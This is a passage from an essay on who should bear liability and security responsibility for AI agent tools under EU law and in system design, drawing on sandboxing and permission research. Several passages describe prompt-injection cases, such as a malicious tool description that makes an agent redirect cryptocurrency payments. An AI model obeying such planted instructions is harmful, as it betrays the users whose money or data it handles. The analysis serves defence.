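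Official pages differ on who has to report. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers without giving them a separate start date, but ENISA says on its platform page that stewards will report "once applicable". The platform page's wording fits the Act, which brought forward the article on manufacturers' reports but left the article extending reporting to stewards at the general date of 11 December 2027. Even then, stewards will have to report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they take part in a product's development.

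### Compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, which a fine under the *Cyber Resilience Act* would not provide to someone who had lost their files. According to the EU, the directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a lack of safety in their products, regardless of fault. Failing to provide security updates can count as a lack of safety.

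The text adopted in October 2024 treats software as a product in its own right. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write them into national law. Products sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

The revised directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for damage caused by the software's defects. Only individuals can claim compensation, and they can claim for destroyed or corrupted data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes.

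### An invented case: the duplicate photos

Suppose a company sells a desktop agent in the EU in 2028, when both laws apply in full. A customer asks it to remove duplicate photos. The agent loads a free, open-source tool server that a volunteer wrote and listed in a free catalogue. The tool treats any two photos with the same file name as duplicates. Cameras reuse file names, so the tool permanently deletes several years of family pictures. Nobody attacked the customer, and the volunteer made an honest mistake.

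| Text | Company | Volunteer | Catalogue | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA guide | Check inputs; limit which files the tool can reach | Check inputs | No specific task | If an organisation: review, sandbox and log the tool |
| Joint guidance | Approve tools and versions; require a person's approval for critical deletions | No specific task beyond general advice to developers | No specific task | If an organisation: name a risk owner and keep approval steps |
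| Cyber Resilience Act | Assess the risk; exercise due diligence on any tool it integrates | No duties | No duties if it only lists free software | No duties |
| Product Liability Directive | Pay compensation if its product was defective | Exempt | Probably nothing to pay | Prove the defect, the loss and the link between them |

The company's position is worst if it included the tool in the agent it sold, because it then had a duty to examine the component. A simple test with two different photos that had the same name would have revealed the mistake. Under the liability directive, the customer could claim against the company for the defective component, but the volunteer who wrote it would be exempt.

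If the customer found the tool in the catalogue, the company could say that it sold a working agent and the customer chose to add something else to it. The customer's best reply would be that the agent itself was unsafe, because it let a new tool permanently delete thousands of files when it could have moved them to a recycle bin or asked for confirmation first. This claim wouldn't depend on whether the tool was a component of the agent. A court would have to decide how much protection a customer can reasonably expect from such a product, and the company would probably rely heavily on any prompt the customer had approved.

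It is also unclear how far the *Cyber Resilience Act* covers an accidental bug. The Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and the company could argue that no such threat was involved. But the Act also requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised, and the customer authorised only the deletion of duplicates. The duty to report is similarly uncertain. Without a malicious actor, there was no actively exploited vulnerability, but a regulator might still treat the loss of important data as a severe incident. The company would have a much weaker case for not reporting if someone had planted the fault in the tool and the agent had run it.

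The volunteer could lose the exemptions by charging for the tool, or by requiring users to provide personal data for purposes such as advertising. The catalogue's position would also change if it sold tools commercially. It might then be the distributor of a product whose author never intended to put it on the market and had not given it a CE marking.

Whether the directive covers the customer's loss depends on what the pictures were for. If the customer were a wedding photographer and the tool had deleted clients' photos, the directive wouldn't cover the lost data, because the photographer used it professionally. The photographer would have to rely on the contract with the company or on other national law, and the company's terms of sale might well exclude losses caused by third-party tools.

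## Who should own the risk

In the photo example, a court would decide who pays, but only after the pictures were lost. A safeguard could have saved them, but people who build and study agents disagree about who should have supplied it. Some would assign that job to the protocol, others to the host, the catalogue or the deployer, and still others would divide it among all four.

A good owner of this risk can see what the code will do and where its input came from, and can enforce a limit. It also helps if one change by that owner protects many deployments, and if the owner loses something when the safeguard fails. No party does well on all four criteria.

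### The protocol and its SDK

OX Security makes the best-known case for fixing the protocol. The protocol's maintainers can reach more deployments with one change than any other party can, including those whose developers never thought about the problem.

But the SDK can't identify who wrote the command it receives, and a safe default is hard to choose. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) used language models to list the access that 296 popular MCP servers need. About 83% needed to connect to a network, 80% to read environment variables and 74% to read files. If the SDK blocked all three, most servers would stop working and developers would soon turn the default off. If it allowed all three, a malicious server would have most of the access it needed.

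### The host that starts the code

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, propose a layer that every agent must pass through and can't switch off. They argue that many current safeguards are optional add-ons running in the same process as the agent. Such an add-on can inspect what the agent sends to a tool, but it may miss what a program started by that tool does. AgentKernel would check content before it reaches the model, track where stored memories came from and have the operating system enforce the permissions for each action. The paper supports this proposal with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, so its case is mainly about design.

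Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBound, which runs each unmodified MCP server in a container that allows only the access listed in a manifest. It stopped a test server from stealing a private key and blocked others from contacting unapproved addresses. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds, so hosts have little reason to leave out such limits for the sake of speed.

AgentBound couldn't stop attacks that stayed within a server's permissions. In one test, a malicious server's tool description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server, so the malicious server didn't need any forbidden access. The host can see both servers, so it is still the best candidate to catch this, but it would need to check the payment as well as use a container.

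### The registry or marketplace

A marketplace handles code before anyone installs it, so it can check the code once for everyone. Pan and colleagues note that users may trust a marketplace and install skills without inspecting them. They put the number of available skills at more than 1.4 million, too many for users to vet. OX's fourth proposal would therefore have marketplaces require signed manifests from verified developers.

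Marketplaces might not have to wait for those developers. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 on model fees to draft manifests for all 296 servers, using two sets of permissions. They sent drafts to the maintainers of 96 servers, and about a quarter replied. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The published accuracy of 80.9% is based on a small sample, the 17 acceptances among 21 verdicts.

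The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 28 of the drafts matched them exactly. Most errors in the other drafts left out access that the server needed. Such omissions are more likely to break a tool than to expose its user, so a marketplace could reasonably publish the drafts and let maintainers correct them.

A manifest does nothing, however, until a host enforces it.

### The deployer who grants access

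Only the deployer knows which folder holds the contracts and which holds old menus. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that users best understand how they will use an AI system but may not know about limitations its developers have already found.

In their documentation, several vendors make deployers responsible for sandboxing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic requires customers to supply the sandbox for its computer-use tool, though it offers a sample container. For its Bash tool, Anthropic provides only the format of the requests, and the customer runs the commands. This is fairly reasonable, because a company that builds on these tools is usually writing its own host and so starts the process itself. It would make much less sense to give the job to someone who had downloaded a finished app.

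Deployers can also control which tools an agent uses. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that almost all hosts automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. An update could therefore give an agent an unapproved tool that can delete code repositories. The paper recommends an allowlist that blocks the new tool, notifies the user and starts a review. The deployer would write the list, but the host would have to enforce it.

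Deployers have the strongest incentive to act because they suffer the loss. But each deployer's work usually protects only one deployment, and many home users don't know how to do it.

### Shared ownership with an explicit handover

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on whoever is best positioned to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the scope the user authorised. The platform the agent connects to would answer for negligent security in its own interface. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, or for "knowingly overriding required warnings". That last condition may not cover a user who sees only a package name and a button, because that user has received little warning.

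*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who controls each layer of an AI system, so that liability for a failed layer can be assigned to whoever controls it. This would work well for the missing pin check in Plugin4Shell but badly for Snyk's chain of two servers, where every component worked as intended and none was responsible for the missing rule.

Shared ownership can also become an excuse for avoiding responsibility. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes the problem of "many hands", in which so many parties contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. It cites research suggesting that companies may create this problem deliberately. Shared ownership therefore needs an *execution contract*, an explicit statement of what code may touch when it runs and who must enforce those limits. Without one, shared ownership could leave the present arrangement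 unchanged.

| Owner | What it can see | What it can enforce | Reach of one change | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol and SDK | The launch command, but not who wrote it | Conditions for starting a server | Every project that installs the new version | Users and deployers |
| Host | The conversation, the launch command and each call | A sandbox, and whether a call goes ahead | Everyone who uses that host | Mostly users, unless a law or contract shifts the loss |
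| Registry or marketplace | The listing and often the code, but not how people use it | What it lists | Everyone who installs from it | Users, though the marketplace may lose their trust |
| Deployer | Its own data, purpose and settings | The access it grants, within the host's options | One person or organisation | The deployer |
| Shared | Each party sees its own part | Each party limits its own part | Depends on who makes the change | Whoever the contract or law names |

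### What the end-to-end argument implies

Network engineers faced a similar choice about which functions belong in a network and which belong in the programs that use it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) made what became known as the end-to-end argument, that some functions can work completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the endpoints.

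"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file between two computers as its main example. The network can check every packet, but a faulty disk or a copying error on either computer could still damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished file back from its disk and calculate a checksum, a short value derived from the contents. The sending program compares that value with the original's and tries again if they differ. Extra checks in the network save some retries but can't replace this final comparison.

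Saltzer and colleagues also describe a network at MIT that checked data as it travelled between gateways, the computers linking its local networks. Programmers assumed that this check made the whole transfer reliable, but nothing protected the data while a gateway stored it. One gateway began swapping two bytes about once in every million bytes. The errors damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand. Companies that relied on pinned plugins similarly assumed that the marketplace's review covered more than it did.

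In the STDIO dispute, the end-to-end argument supports Anthropic, because only the application can tell where a launch command came from. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) discusses a stricter version of the argument, which Saltzer and colleagues gave in 1998. Under this version, a layer should perform a function only if everyone using the layer needs it and the layer can do the whole job. Checking launch commands in the SDK meets neither condition, because an application with one fixed command doesn't need the check and the SDK can't complete it for other applications.

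The lower layers should still provide some protection. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument "not an absolute rule" and accept that a partial safeguard can be useful. They suggest that a network might encrypt all its traffic to stop a misbehaving program from leaking information, although carefully designed applications would still encrypt their own data. A sandbox similarly limits what a program can do when it may not be trustworthy.

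Trust also helps identify the right endpoint. The file converter is at one end of an MCP connection, but its user has little reason to rely on a stranger's program to restrain itself. Clark and Blumenthal replace "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", and would put a function wherever an application can perform it reliably and the user can trust it to. They give the example of mail servers that filter viruses before a message reaches a vulnerable computer. For the converter, this reasoning favours having the host restrict it, with the operating system enforcing the limit. MCP's rules for tools put the firmest duties on the server, which seems the wrong end.

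### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

According to Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed replacing the search for fault with simpler rules that place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", also called the least-cost avoider. The aim is to minimize the total cost of accidents, which includes the costs of injuries, preventing them, spreading losses and running the legal system.

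Suppose 10,000 people use the same desktop agent, and each would need an hour to set up a sandbox. Together they would need 10,000 hours, and many would still get it wrong. If the host's developers could build a good default in 1,000 hours, they could prevent harm with less effort than the users, even though each user knows more about their own files. But if a company with a security team writes its own host, the company may well be the one that can prevent harm with the least effort.

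Under both principles, the host has the strongest claim to be the default owner of the risk from programs on a home user's computer. It has the information to set a limit and can do so once for all its users. The main problem is its weak incentive to do so, which liability for lost files would strengthen.

The principles conflict over launch commands. Under the end-to-end argument, each application should check the commands itself, but under the least-cost principle, the SDK should carry a single warning, even an incomplete one. The sensible compromise is for the SDK to warn developers by default and for the application to decide which commands to accept. The MIT case suggests that the warning should make clear that the SDK hasn't checked where the command came from, or developers may assume that it has.

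Private data raises a similar conflict. The end-to-end argument favours making the deployer responsible, because the deployer knows which files are sensitive, but configuring a sandbox takes a lot of work for someone who has never done it. The host can reduce that work by asking a question the user can answer, such as which folder the converter may open, and then enforcing the answer as a limit.

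Assigning liability by cost alone can also put it on someone who can't pay. The volunteer who wrote the photo tool could probably have fixed its bug more cheaply than anyone else, but may have no money to compensate the customer. Making volunteers liable might also persuade them to stop publishing free tools. These are good reasons to put the liability on a company that profits from including the tool, as EU law does.

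### When a new file format removed the danger

Machine-learning developers had a similar problem with model files, and they largely solved it without settling who should own the risk. Many saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Opening a downloaded model could therefore run code that its author hid inside.

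Python's documentation warns people to open only pickle files they trust, which leaves users to decide which files to trust. Scanners can look for calls to dangerous functions, but they can miss calls they don't recognise, and some harmless files make unusual calls too.

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large site for sharing models, introduced a format called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file holds a short description of the model's numbers, followed by the numbers. It has no place for instructions, so loading the file doesn't run its author's code. Users no longer have to judge whether a file's hidden instructions are safe, though the program that reads the file could still have a bug, and the model could still give harmful answers.

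This worked because a model's weights are only numbers. Nobody needed them to run code, and that ability was a side effect of a convenient format. Some parts of an agent's tools don't need to run code either. A skill that only explains how to format a report doesn't need a scripts folder or embedded commands, so a host could offer a text-only type of skill and refuse to run any code that came with it.

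The file converter is different because its purpose is to run code, so a new format couldn't remove the code without also removing the converter. Even some models in safetensors format need extra Python code to work, and users still have to decide whether to trust that code.

Text is also riskier for an agent than numbers are for a program that loads a model. AIR's test skill contained no malicious code, yet it sent agents to a page that AIR could change. A text-only format would protect the computer from bundled scripts but not the agent from bad instructions.

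### WebAgents: permissions tied to an exact package

Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, took an approach much like that of safetensors by designing a signed package that contains an agent's workflow, instructions and requirements, but no scripts. The package's author declares what it needs, such as access to a travel profile, but the recipient's software decides which tools and data to provide.

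The software checks the package's signature and contents. The user then approves permissions and chooses a model, and the software records these choices together with the exact package in a "Run Plan". It checks everything again immediately before the package runs, and does not start the package if it or the permissions no longer match the plan. In Plugin4Shell, the agents had skipped a check of this kind.

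To test the design, Fenoglio and colleagues created 716 violations, such as altered packages, missing consent and attempts to use unapproved tools. The system blocked them all and accepted all 295 matching harmless cases. The researchers then removed the safeguards one at a time. Without the final check against the plan, the system caught only 30.9% of the changes made after approval. These results are useful evidence that the individual checks matter and that the system doesn't block violations simply by refusing everything. The automatic checks took a median of less than half a second for each of the three packages the researchers timed.

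The perfect score applies only to violations the researchers designed, many of them variants of the same 61 templates. They simulated the models and outside services, and tested the contract's logic, not whether an operating system could contain a hostile program. The design also assumes the recipient's software is trustworthy. A malicious instruction can still misuse a tool the user has approved.

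WebAgents therefore offers a good model for the handover between author, distributor and host, but it avoids the hardest part by leaving executable code out of packages. A stranger's converter couldn't include its own script, so the host would have to supply a conversion tool. Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that packages with executable code would need another layer of isolation.

### Responsibility boundaries inside a program

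*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) proposes writing each agent's authority into the program. In the paper's language, Touba, a developer declares which tools an agent may use and who may call it. The model can suggest any action, but the runtime checks these declarations before it starts a tool.

In their example, an invoice desk can ask an invoice clerk to record an invoice, but only the clerk can use the recording tool. When a scripted test made the desk call the tool directly, the runtime refused and the register stayed empty. In a second test, a person approved a step that led to a write, but the runtime refused again because the tool lacked permission to write. Requiring permission even after approval is a sensible rule for agents in general, because a tired user's click on "approve" shouldn't create permissions that nobody had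 granted.

Lo and colleagues also ran seven business tasks with seven models, comparing two versions of Touba's interface with three common agent frameworks. Agents failed in 67 of the 1,225 runs. The higher-scoring Touba interface completed every run on six models and 30 of 35 on GPT-4o mini, an old model. Nothing else did better on any model, though there were often ties. Every interval for the difference between the two Touba interfaces included zero, so the results don't show that either was better.

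These runs measured whether agents finished their work, and Touba's permission checks refused nothing during them. The runs suggest that declared boundaries needn't interfere with ordinary tasks, but the evidence that the boundaries stop forbidden actions comes from the scripted tests. Lo and colleagues also prove that their model of the system never starts a tool without the required checks. The proof assumes that the checks are correct and that every action passes through them, which existing hosts often get wrong.

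The design leaves a risk in delegation. The clerk can do things that the desk can't, so a compromised desk could send the clerk harmful requests that look valid. Zheng and Zhang's rule for A2A, that an agent can't pass on powers it never had, wouldn't prevent this, because the clerk would be using its own powers. Lo and colleagues suggest giving the clerk narrower tasks and having the service that carries out the request make further checks.

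They treat legal accountability as a separate question for organisations. Touba's records could show a court which agent had permission to pay a false invoice, but the court would still have to decide whether the software's maker or the company that granted the permission should bear the loss.
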